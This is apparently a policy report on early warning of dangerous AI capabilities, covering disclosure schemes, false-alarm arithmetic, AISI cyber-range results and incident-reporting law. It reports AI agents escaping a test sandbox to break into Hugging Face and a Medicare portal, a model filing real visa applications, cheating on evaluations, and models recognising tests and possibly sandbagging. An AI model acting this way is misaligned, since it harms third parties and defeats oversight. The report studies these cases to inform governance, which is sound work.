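A signal is useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, a proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, describes how signals could reach such people within the United States. A dual-use capability is one that could help both attackers and defenders. The proposal draws on the way security researchers report software flaws.

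Suppose a university researcher discovers that a new model can find serious flaws in the controllers used in electrical substations. The proposal's term for this researcher is a *finder*. The developer's own staff could also be finders. So could government agencies, which is why the proposal recommends that Congress fund more government involvement in testing. The researcher reports to the developer, which should already have a published procedure for receiving such reports.

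The report then goes to a *coordinator*, an office inside the US government that Congress would choose. Some reports would be voluntary and others could be compulsory. The coordinator collects the evidence and decides which reports are important enough to pass on. It can do this consistently only if everyone describes and ranks capabilities the same way, so under the proposal, a body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology would develop a common language with the companies.

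The coordinator sends the important reports to *defenders*, which are working groups of government agencies, each with a lead agency. The Department of Energy might lead the group for substations. The defenders analyse the danger further and respond, perhaps by getting the manufacturer to repair its controllers and warning power companies. The developer follows a response plan it wrote beforehand. It may also help the defenders use the model to find the flaws before attackers do, since the process is also meant to spread news of capabilities useful for defence.

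The comparison with software flaws is imperfect. A company can usually release a fix for its own product, which customers then install. An AI developer can restrict its own model, but it can't remove the ability from a competitor's model or from weights that people have already downloaded. Defenders therefore have to do more of the work, and they need the information sooner.

The proposal covers only American companies, law and agencies. Under this process, a power company in Kenya that uses the same controllers would be warned only if an American agency or the manufacturer decided to tell it. Apollo's scheme goes further, because its institutes would alert each other across borders, but it also leaves out countries without an institute.

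Both schemes also make someone responsible for deciding which reports to pass on. An office will overwhelm the defenders if it forwards every report, but if it waits for certainty it will sometimes fail to warn them of a real danger.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a fairly accurate test can produce mostly false alarms if dangerous jumps in ability are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of 1,000 new models (5%) bring such a jump. A test that catches 80% of the jumps flags 40 of those 50 models. If it also wrongly flags 10% of the other 950, it adds 95 false alarms. Only 40 of the 135 alarms, or about 30%, are then real, although the test gives the right answer for roughly nine models in ten.

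A stricter test might catch 60% of the jumps and wrongly flag only 2% of the rest.

| Per 1,000 models | First test | Stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| Real alarms | 40 | 30 |
| False alarms | 95 | 19 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 30% | 61% |
| Jumps missed | 10 | 20 |

In general, if *p* is the share of models that bring a jump, *d* the share of jumps the test catches and *f* the share of other models it wrongly flags, then:

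share of alarms that are real = *pd* ÷ (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on *p*. If 20% of new models brought a jump, 67% of the first test's alarms would be real, even though the test was no better. Nobody knows the value of *p* for frontier models, and it may well change from year to year.

Which test is better depends on how much damage a missed jump does. Suppose each alarm leads to one round of emergency work, which costs 1 unit and prevents the harm if the alarm is real, while each missed jump does *L* units of damage. The total loss is then 135 + 10*L* with the first test and 49 + 20*L* with the stricter one, so the first is better whenever *L* is above 8.6. If a successful attack on the power grid would do 100 units of damage, a government should accept the extra false alarms.

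It can also use two tests in sequence, as the Frontier Model Forum's developers do when a quick indicator leads to a thorough assessment. Suppose a second test confirms 95% of the real alarms and dismisses 90% of the false ones. Of the 135 alarms, 38 real and about 10 false ones remain, so about 80% are now real, and the number of missed jumps rises only from 10 to 12. This assumes that the two tests' errors are unrelated, which is optimistic. The second test also takes time. The Forum says the kind of assessment developers use near a threshold takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, and longer if they find something that needs more investigation.

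### What false alarms do to the people who receive them

The chance that the first three alarms are all false is about 35% with the first test and about 6% with the stricter one. A minister who has paid for three rounds of emergency work and seen no attack may reasonably demand more proof before paying for a fourth. Getting that proof uses up warning time, and the fourth alarm may be real. Hospitals have a similar problem called alarm fatigue, in which staff hear so many needless monitor alerts that they begin to silence them or respond slowly.

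Warnings may also change at the source. A developer that critics accuse of exaggerating to advertise its model may wait until it is certain before issuing another warning. It would in effect have switched to the stricter test without telling anyone, so recipients would find its silence more reassuring than they should.

Recipients also have difficulty learning which warnings were real. If a power company repairs its network after a warning and no attack follows, the warning may have been false, or the attackers may have gone elsewhere because of the repairs. Even after a false alarm, the repairs may still be useful, because they also protect the network against ordinary criminals. False alarms do the most harm when the response helps only against the predicted threat, such as shutting down a service for a week.

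Graded warnings can reduce the damage from false alarms. American weather forecasters issue a tornado "watch" when conditions make a tornado possible and a "warning" when someone has seen one or it shows up on radar. People need to do very little during a watch, so they can tolerate many that aren't followed by a tornado. Apollo's gradient could serve the same purpose. A response team might only check its contact lists and backups when an early precursor appears, while a crossed threshold would justify cancelling leave.

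Missed jumps in capability are harder to notice than false alarms, and some come from testing a model without the software an attacker would use. Constantin (2026) reports in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* that when Booz Allen set 18 models to break into a live network, only Claude Mythos finished. A cheap harness, a program that gives a model tools and manages its work, then closed the gap between Mythos and the other models, so a government that had read only the original ranking would have been watching only Mythos.

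### A real record: Britain's network attacks in 2026

AISI's test results on its simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges, are one of the few public records long enough to show how much warning government tests provide. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to succeed on one, a range called The Last Ones. The network was small and weakly defended, nobody was defending it during the attack, and the model faced no penalty for setting off security alerts. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, vulnerable company networks once it had access to them, but couldn't say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

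The model had also failed on Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an industrial control system. AISI noted that it had got stuck on the range's ordinary office computers, so the failure was little evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of the same model soon completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six of ten.

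AISI said in April that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models, and it began building harder ones. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. It simulates a company doing sensitive research, with separate networks for its offices, administrators and researchers. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike the earlier ranges, it had no deliberately vulnerable path for the models to find.

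Two models completed the range the first time AISI used it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range to remain unbeaten for much longer, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

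The result should be interpreted with some caution. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, according to Zorz (2026) in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. The range had automatic protection on its machines but no security staff to respond, and one important Windows protection was off for technical reasons. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. However, AISI thinks that better supporting software, a bigger budget or human guidance could improve the models' results.

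Irregular's earlier assessment found no successful attack on a fully hardened target. This doesn't contradict AISI's result, because the two testers used different targets and neither covered every kind of defence. But a government that had read only Irregular's assessment in September might have relaxed, and would have had good reason to regret it when AISI's result came three months later.

#### How many days the results gave

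AISI gave useful notice of the weaker capability when it reported in April that a model could take over a small, badly defended network. A state that acted on the report had about six months before attackers could download a comparable model, if Epoch AI's cybersecurity index is a fair guide to network attacks. Following the accompanying advice, such as installing updates and keeping logs, required no access to the model.

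The notice of the stronger capability was much shorter. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November and published on 1 December, about two weeks after OpenAI launched the model. For GPT-6 Astra, AISI published 89 days after release and 116 days after OpenAI's first notice. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a rapid advance since April, but people outside the institute learned the extent of that advance only after the models were on sale, though with their safeguards on.

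The usual lag suggests that attackers will get an open-weight equivalent of GPT-6 Astra between early January and early April 2027. If they do, a state that first took the danger seriously on 1 December will have 33 to 123 days to prepare. If preparation takes 180 days, that state will be exposed for 57 to 147 days. A state that started on 7 August, the day of OpenAI's first notice, will have 149 to 239 days, so it will be exposed for at most 31 days and possibly not at all. The lag may not hold for such a large jump, but the state that started in August will have 116 more days to prepare whenever attackers get the model.

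AISI may still have given the British government, or other governments, a much earlier warning than it gave the public. Its December result also independently confirmed OpenAI's Critical rating, which is valuable to anyone who distrusted the company's own account. But for a state that depends on publications, the result came too late to be an early warning and could only help check one from August.

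The pattern of scores on Zero Energy also makes the next jump hard to predict. On The Last Ones, models were getting further along the attack before one finished it. On Zero Energy, one generation failed in every attempt and the next succeeded in every completed run. Such a result gives hardly any advance notice unless testers also publish how far the failed attempts got. The range took five months to build and may be of little use for comparing the next generation, so AISI has to start building again.

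Successful runs also need checking. In July AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that reaches the answer by a shortcut hasn't shown the skill the testers wanted to measure, and a score that includes such runs can raise a false alarm. Outsiders can't rely on the score until someone has read the records of what the model did.

### When the model recognises the test

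Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) describes how several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings.

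Clues are hard to remove from a test environment. In an experiment AISI described in April, staff put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) on the institute's research platform. Despite their initial countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, worked out who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

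Test recognition is mainly a problem for reassuring results. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model able to deceive people and recognise tests could appear harmless during an evaluation and behave differently after release. It recommends giving outside evaluators deeper access, including to a model's internal workings, so that they can detect when the model recognises a test but doesn't mention it in its written reasoning.

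The false-alarm example shows how much this could matter. The first test clears 865 of the 1,000 models, and 10 of those, about 1.2%, are dangerous. Now suppose that half of the dangerous models it would have caught recognise the test and hide their ability. The test then catches 20 dangerous models instead of 40 and misses 30 instead of 10. It clears 885 models, of which 3.4% are dangerous. A clean result is almost three times as likely to be wrong, and evaluators could not tell this from the result itself.

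Nobody has shown that half of dangerous models do this, and considering whether a situation is a test is different from deliberately failing it. The concern is also greater for tests of behaviour than for tests of ability. A model can easily pass a test of whether it will sabotage its user's work by behaving well while someone is watching. To hide its hacking ability, it would have to hold back on a task it could complete. The Astra models did not hold back enough to hide their ability on Zero Energy, although that doesn't rule out further abilities they didn't show.

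In 43% of Anthropic's automated behavioural audits of Mythos 5.2, evidence from inside the model suggested that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. The figures for three recent Anthropic models were between 32% and 36%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change in the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, readers know that the audits are less reliable than they look but can't tell whether they make the model seem safer or more dangerous than it is.

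Recognizing a test can also make a model behave worse. After the July incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the exercise in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were only simulated people. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results with other companies' models.

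They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning suggests that it believes it is in a simulation. This seems right, because in July the belief was false and the model was dealing with a real software maintainer. A government should therefore be slow to dismiss an alarming test result on the grounds that the model thought it was only a test. If a model that often recognises tests gets a reassuring result, the government should ask what the evaluators did to check whether recognition had affected the result.

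## Who is told, when, and under what duty

A government can question a test result only if it knows the result exists, and it usually depends on the developer to tell it. A few laws now require developers to notify someone. A developer can give notice of a capability, reporting that a model can do something dangerous before anyone has been harmed, or notice of an incident, reporting that something has already gone wrong. OpenAI's message of 7 August about Astra was a notice of capability, but nearly all the legal deadlines are for incidents.

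### The duties and their gaps

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reports that only China and the EU had made incident reporting compulsory for general-purpose AI by July 2025. California and New York have since passed their own laws.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, specifies the deadline in days.

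California's duty comes from the state legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53. The final text of New York's RAISE Act is the State Senate's *S. 8828*. The act is not yet in force; the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as its start date.

The US federal demand is a statement of 9 October 2026 from the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) published it in full in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*.

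| Duty | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Notice to other states | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; infringement of fundamental-rights duties; serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, "as appropriate", national authorities in the EU | No duty outside the EU; sharing is possible under confidentiality agreements | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
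| EU code of practice (signatories only) | The same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other harms | As above | As above | None of its own |
| California, SB 53 | Four kinds of "critical safety incident", mostly involving death, injury or catastrophe | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority such as the police | No duty; the state may pass reports to the federal government and state agencies | $1 million per violation |
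| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Almost the same four kinds | 72 hours from a finding or a reasonable belief; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk | New office in the Department of Financial Services | No duty; the office may pass reports to "other governmental entities" | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| US task force statement | "Incidents involving their models", with no definition | Immediately | Federal officials, through a channel still under construction | None mentioned | None stated |

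None of the five obliges anyone to tell a government outside the jurisdiction.

The two American states also set a high threshold for what counts as an incident. Three of the four kinds they define require death, bodily injury or a catastrophe (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage). If someone steals the weights of a frontier model, the developer has no duty under these provisions to report the theft until it leads to an injury, and by then the thief may have had the model for months. The fourth kind, which doesn't require any harm, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Fischer and Presta (2026) conclude in *AI Goes Off Script* that no escape by an AI agent has clearly met the threshold so far.

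In both states, the duty covers only frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A very capable model trained with fewer operations falls outside it, although California encourages developers to report incidents involving such models. Both states also limit the penalties to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so a smaller frontier developer must report but faces no fine under these provisions if it doesn't.

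The European definition has already caused problems. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI told the AI Office, but Fischer and Presta report that the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Anthropic is also under investigation, according to Euronews, as cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

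Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the attack. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider it reportable but warn that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta are more doubtful, because nobody died, no critical infrastructure failed and the attack did no serious damage to property. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding. The question is difficult partly because the Act leaves many terms in its definition of a serious incident vague or undefined (DLA Piper, 2025). In another case, RubyGems, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report, although the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company (Euractiv, *EXCLUSIF : OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*).

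The American federal demand for notification followed an incident at Anthropic. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how Anthropic asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it. It filed 20 visa applications this way, and the department processed none of them. After Anthropic disclosed the incident, the task force declared that notification was "not optional".

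It did not explain what would happen to a company that stayed silent. A task force's statement is also not a statute, so a court would probably not enforce it on its own.

*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force, at its first meeting on 15 October, assigned Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, to build a system through which developers would report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force discussed no new laws or rules. It also started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle the technology.

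The next day, three federal agencies published guidance with a much broader definition of an incident than either state's. It covers any significant action that an agent takes without instructions and that compromises its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is harmed. It also covers near misses. Hoefer thinks the visa applications look a lot like such an incident. But the guidance is voluntary, while California backs its narrower duty with fines.

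### Notice before any harm

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes incident reporting as a way to create an "early warning system". The guidance covers a separate duty for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but the hope that incident reports will give early warning is common. California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that these reports would help the government respond if dangerous capabilities emerged. However, the law's definition of an incident mostly requires harm, so it usually excludes cases where a model gains a dangerous capability but hasn't hurt anyone.

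The task force's statement covers only incidents. The EU, California and New York require some information about models before any harm occurs, but on slower schedules. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass the Act's computing threshold. The notice can come months before release, but it reveals little about what the model will be able to do. Signatories of the code must also send the AI Office a report on the model's risks, normally by the day of release. California and New York require developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments by release day and to submit a confidential summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

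In the Astra case, these rules would have added little to what OpenAI volunteered. A risk report due at release could have arrived 28 days after the company's first suspicion on 6 August, and a quarterly summary even later. US officials learn of a capability earlier than this mainly through voluntary testing.

SB 53 fines large developers that break their own published safety frameworks, so a large developer that promised in its framework to notify governments of a crossed threshold would have a legal duty to do so. However, the developer writes the framework and can change it, provided that it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

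Legislators prefer to tie reporting duties to incidents partly because a deadline needs a starting moment. A break-in has a date, whereas OpenAI took almost four weeks to go from suspecting Astra's capability to confirming it. New York's incident rule suggests a solution, because its 72-hour deadline can run from a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. A similar rule for capabilities would have required notice of Astra by 9 August. It would also produce more false alarms, so the first notice would have to take recipients little effort to answer.

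### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it in September. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach, then emailed a general public inbox. Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI apologised and acknowledged it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation.

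None of the duties in the table clearly required it to tell Australia. The breach caused no reported death or injury, so California's deadline did not apply, and New York's law was not yet in force. The European definition fits a statistics portal poorly, and a report would have gone to Brussels anyway. The task force did not make its demand until October. Australia's data-breach law requires the organisation that holds the personal data to give notice, which doesn't help if that organisation doesn't know about the intrusion.

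A shorter deadline would have helped, but less than the three-month delay suggests. Two of Anthropic's incidents show a similar pattern.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer noticed | When the affected body heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | June | About August | September |
| False homicide tip to Philadelphia police (Anthropic) | July | Late September | Early October |
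| Visa applications (Anthropic) | May and August | Late September | 8 October |

If a 72-hour rule had covered all three, Australia would have heard about four weeks sooner, and the American bodies perhaps one or two weeks sooner. The rest of the delay came before the developers noticed anything. A deadline that starts at discovery gives a company no reason to look harder, so a duty to keep and review logs of what agents do may help more than a shorter deadline. The voluntary federal guidance recommends tamper-resistant logs.

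Companies also have a reason to investigate slowly. Hoefer points out that a candid report of what engineers knew and when is useful to plaintiffs and prosecutors as well as to other developers. American aviation has dealt with this problem for decades by usually waiving penalties for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes to a NASA-run system. The task force took a similar approach in November, when it urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. This could encourage earlier reports, but too much protection would weaken the incentive to prevent incidents.

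### Weaknesses in cryptography

Late in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government about weaknesses their models had helped find in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank payments, private messages and software updates. Most countries rely on the same few public algorithms, so such a weakness can matter greatly to governments that had no part in finding it.

The New York Times reported in early December that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies' 5 December *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced no pause. They wrote that they had restricted access to the findings, were adding safeguards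 to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, and saw no immediate threat to the public.

Shafi Goldwasser, a leading cryptographer, replied in the essay *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026). She wants careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that a discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If a rival finds the same weakness during a pause, the pause will have delayed only the people working on a replacement.

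The incident laws don't cover this case, because finding a weakness isn't an incident. The US government heard early because the companies chose to tell it. Other governments now know that weaknesses exist, but without the findings they can't work out which of their own systems to replace first. They also have reason to be uneasy about the NSA's role, since the agency both protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones. The public reports don't show that it wants to exploit these weaknesses, but those governments can't rule that out.

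Early notice is unusually valuable here because replacing an algorithm is slow. In 2005, researchers published a serious attack on SHA-1, an algorithm for checking that data is unaltered. Others demonstrated a practical version in 2017, and American government systems have until the end of 2030 to stop using SHA-1. Spies can also record encrypted traffic now and read it once they have a method. Secrets that must last for years are therefore exposed before attackers can decrypt them, and the simple formula for exposed days leaves out this earlier period.

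### What states already owe each other

Governments have faced a similar problem with nuclear accidents and epidemics. When a reactor exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union made no public announcement until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power plant had detected the fallout. Five months later, states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that could cross a border and affect another state's safety. The state responsible must "forthwith" tell the International Atomic Energy Agency and the states that may be affected what happened, when and where, but there is no fine for failing to do so.

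Compliance has been mixed. Japan informed the agency about the emergency at Fukushima on the day of the earthquake in March 2011, but South Korea complained the next month that Japan had released contaminated water into the sea without telling it first. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, which Masson and colleagues (2019) traced to the southern Urals. They thought a nuclear reprocessing plant there was the likely source, but Russia denied any accident at the plant. Russia could also have argued that the convention didn't apply, because the amounts over Europe were too small to harm health. As with the AI Act, a state can dispute whether an event was serious enough to report.

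The International Health Regulations, which the World Health Organization (WHO) administers, define the trigger more precisely. A state must notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing that an outbreak meets at least two of four criteria: it is serious, it is unusual, it could spread internationally, or it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. A few diseases, including smallpox, always require notice. The WHO can also ask a state to confirm unofficial reports, and the state must give a first reply within 24 hours.

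On 31 December 2019 the WHO found a public notice from Wuhan's health authority about cases of pneumonia. It asked China for information on 1 January and received it on 3 January, later than the rules allow. By contrast, South Africa quickly reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021. Within about two days, Britain, the EU and the United States had announced travel restrictions on southern Africa. A government that saw this might well hesitate before its next report, and so might an AI company that expects a warning to bring lawsuits or a ban.

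Both treaties rely on the state knowing what has happened. With reactors it usually does, because operators need a licence and must report to a regulator. An American nuclear plant must notify the federal regulator within an hour of declaring an emergency. No comparable federal statute covers American AI developers. If the United States signed a treaty with the 1986 wording, it would be promising to pass on information that its companies might not have given it.

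Outsiders can detect radiation and sick patients, so a government that conceals an accident risks being found out by its neighbours. A new AI capability produces no such evidence while the model stays inside the company. The home government may also want to keep the capability for its own use, a motive that rarely applies to a reactor fire.

The treaties are better suited to incidents than to capabilities. The Medicare breach had a date, a known victim and a responsible company in one country, so a rule like the nuclear convention's could have worked if Washington had known about the breach. Both treaties require states to name a contact point that others can reach at any hour. Australia and other governments could publish such a contact point for AI developers now, without a treaty, and developers would then have no excuse for writing to a public inbox.

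### Telling a few or telling many

The strongest reason for telling only a few governments is that secrets leak. Suppose each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking a finding. With five recipients, the chance of at least one leak is about 5%. With 50 it is 39%, and with 190, roughly the number of countries in the world, it is 85%. The real chances are unknown and surely differ between governments.

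The harm from a leak depends on what the notice contains. The details of a software flaw may be all an attacker needs. The news that Astra can break into hardened systems is much less useful to someone who doesn't have Astra, although it may encourage rivals to build something similar. The risk of leaks therefore justifies restricting the details of flaws, but it is a weak reason to withhold news of capabilities.

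Commercial secrecy is a weaker objection to confidential notice. California and New York let developers redact trade secrets from published documents, and both states exempt incident reports from public-records laws. A company may still worry that a foreign government will pass its methods to a local competitor, but a useful warning seldom needs to describe those methods.

The choice is harder for flaws, and governments have different interests. In the earlier invented example, a state needs 180 days to prepare, and attackers independently find the flaw on day 240. The developer can tell a few favoured states on day 30, or tell everyone.

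| | Exposed days, favoured state | Exposed days, other state |
|---|---|---|
| Only a few states hear, and nobody leaks | 0 | 180 |
| Every state hears, and nobody leaks | 0 | 0 |
| Every state hears, and attackers get the leak on day 60 | 150 | 150 |

Wide notice leaves the other states better off even if it leaks, but the favoured states can only lose by it. This may explain some of their reluctance to share, even if their officials care about everyone else.

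The result changes if attackers might never find the flaw on their own. Let *r* be the chance that they find it by day 240, and *l* the chance that wide notice leaks on day 60. Ignoring the small risk of a leak among the few who are told under secrecy, an excluded state can expect 180*r* exposed days under secrecy and 150*l* under wide notice. It is better off with wide notice if *r* is more than about 0.83*l*. If the chance of a leak is 85%, *r* has to be above 71%.

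Goldwasser in effect argues that *r* is high. Open-weight models lag only a short time behind the frontier, which supports this view for capabilities in general. The evidence is weaker for a particular cryptographic flaw, since some have stayed hidden for decades, but rediscovery should become more likely each year as models improve and more people have access to them.

Keeping a secret among a few can also fail badly. The NSA developed a method of breaking into Windows computers, later known as EternalBlue, and kept the flaw behind it from Microsoft for years. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the method in April. In May, criminals used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England. The fix had been available to everyone for two months, but many of the affected organisations had not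 installed it. Its release gave hospitals a way to protect themselves without giving them, or most attackers, a working method of attack.

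## Testing before release: levels of access and the US voluntary system

A developer's warning is more useful if someone else can check it. How well they can check it depends on what the developer lets them see and do.

At a minimum, a developer can share its test results, as OpenAI did in Astra's system card. If it also shares its methods, including the tools, the number of attempts and the token allowance, readers can judge how hard the testers tried. Outsiders who can query the model can investigate their own questions, such as whether it can attack the controllers in their country's power stations. Querying a version without safeguards reveals abilities that refusals would hide. In Astra's case, refusals hid nearly all of its ability to write exploits. Finally, evaluators may be able to inspect a model's internals, the calculations that produce its answers.

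### Three levels of access

Under the EU's code of practice, developers should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code doesn't explain what that means in practice. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose three levels that combine access to the model with information about it.

| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the developer tells them | What the results support | When it might be suitable |
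|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Send requests and read the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Minimal: for example, a list of safeguards | Basic assurance, and the discovery of some weaknesses | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2, "grey-box" | Also see the probability of each possible next token, observe some internal activity and train the model on their own data | Substantial: for example, how the developer ran its tests and how well its filters work | A better estimate of the most the model can do | A significant jump in capability |
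| AL3, "white-box" | Also see and change the model's internal activity | Comprehensive: for example, full internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data | Probably the most accurate assessment of risk, including abilities that ordinary questions miss | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

Black-box access can be much better than a public subscription. Charnock and colleagues use the term to cover access to unfinished versions of the model, access to a version that was never trained to refuse requests, and the ability to switch off safety filters. If a developer offers a government "black-box access", the government should therefore ask whether the safeguards will be on.

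Evaluators also need time. The code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with one to three weeks can run existing tests but usually can't design new ones or repeat those that fail. A longer period takes more of the developer's staff time and may delay the release. The developer may also change the model during those weeks and release a version the evaluators didn't test.

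### One cyber question at each level

Suppose a government wants to know whether a new model can take over a well-defended company network without human help. The test results in this example are invented.

The developer reports that the model failed and, in its description of the method, that the test consisted of 20 attempts with 10 million tokens each. AISI found that models completed one simulated attack on a company only with at least 30 million tokens, so the failure may be due to the small token allowance.

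At AL1, the government's evaluators run their own test with a larger allowance. The ordinary version refuses 15 times and fails five times. A version without refusals fails all 20 times. This is better evidence, but the model might still succeed occasionally. If *q* is the highest success rate that would produce 20 straight failures at least 5% of the time, then:

(1 − *q*)<sup>20</sup> = 0.05, so *q* is about 14%

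If attempts are independent, a model with a true success rate of 1% would fail all 20 attempts 82% of the time, but an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. One long simulated attack cost $46 in AISI's tests, so 100 attempts at that price would cost about $4,600. Evaluators therefore can't treat 20 failures as proof of safety, because an attacker can try many more times.

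At AL2, the evaluators can read the probabilities the model assigns to its next token. They may find that it gives the crucial command a 0.5% chance, even though it never produced that command in their 20 attempts. Reading probabilities works better for a single decisive step than for a long attack with many possible routes. The evaluators can also train the model on records of successful attacks. If it then succeeds in six of 20 attempts, someone who stole the model could presumably get the same result with the same training, but the evaluators won't know whether the training revealed an existing ability or taught a new one.

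At AL3, evaluators can examine the model's internal activity during the earlier failures. Suppose they find a pattern they associate with deliberate underperformance, suppress it, and see the untrained model succeed in four of 20 attempts. The earlier failures were then poor evidence that the model lacked the ability. If they find no such pattern, they have more reason to think the model failed because it lacked the ability, although they may have missed a pattern they don't yet know how to recognise.

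Information from the developer can save the evaluators some of this work. The developer's full internal reports might include a successful attack that the published summary left out. With minimal disclosure, the evaluators might get only a yes-or-no assurance, like the one OpenAI once gave METR that METR's findings didn't contradict the company's own. Even at AL3, evaluators can't be sure that their practice network resembles real ones or that an attacker won't build a better harness.

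### The risks of giving access

Each level of access gives outsiders more to steal, leak or misuse. Evaluators usually receive a model's next-token probabilities as log-probabilities, which can help someone work out the model's size and architecture. Records of custom training may contain ways around the safeguards. With white-box access, an evaluator might be able to reconstruct parts of the model or even its weights. A dishonest evaluator could also use the version without refusals to carry out a real attack.

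Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, map these dangers for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. Their matrix sets six types of access, from ordinary queries to the model's internals, training data and computing infrastructure, against seven security risks:

- model theft
- capability reconstruction
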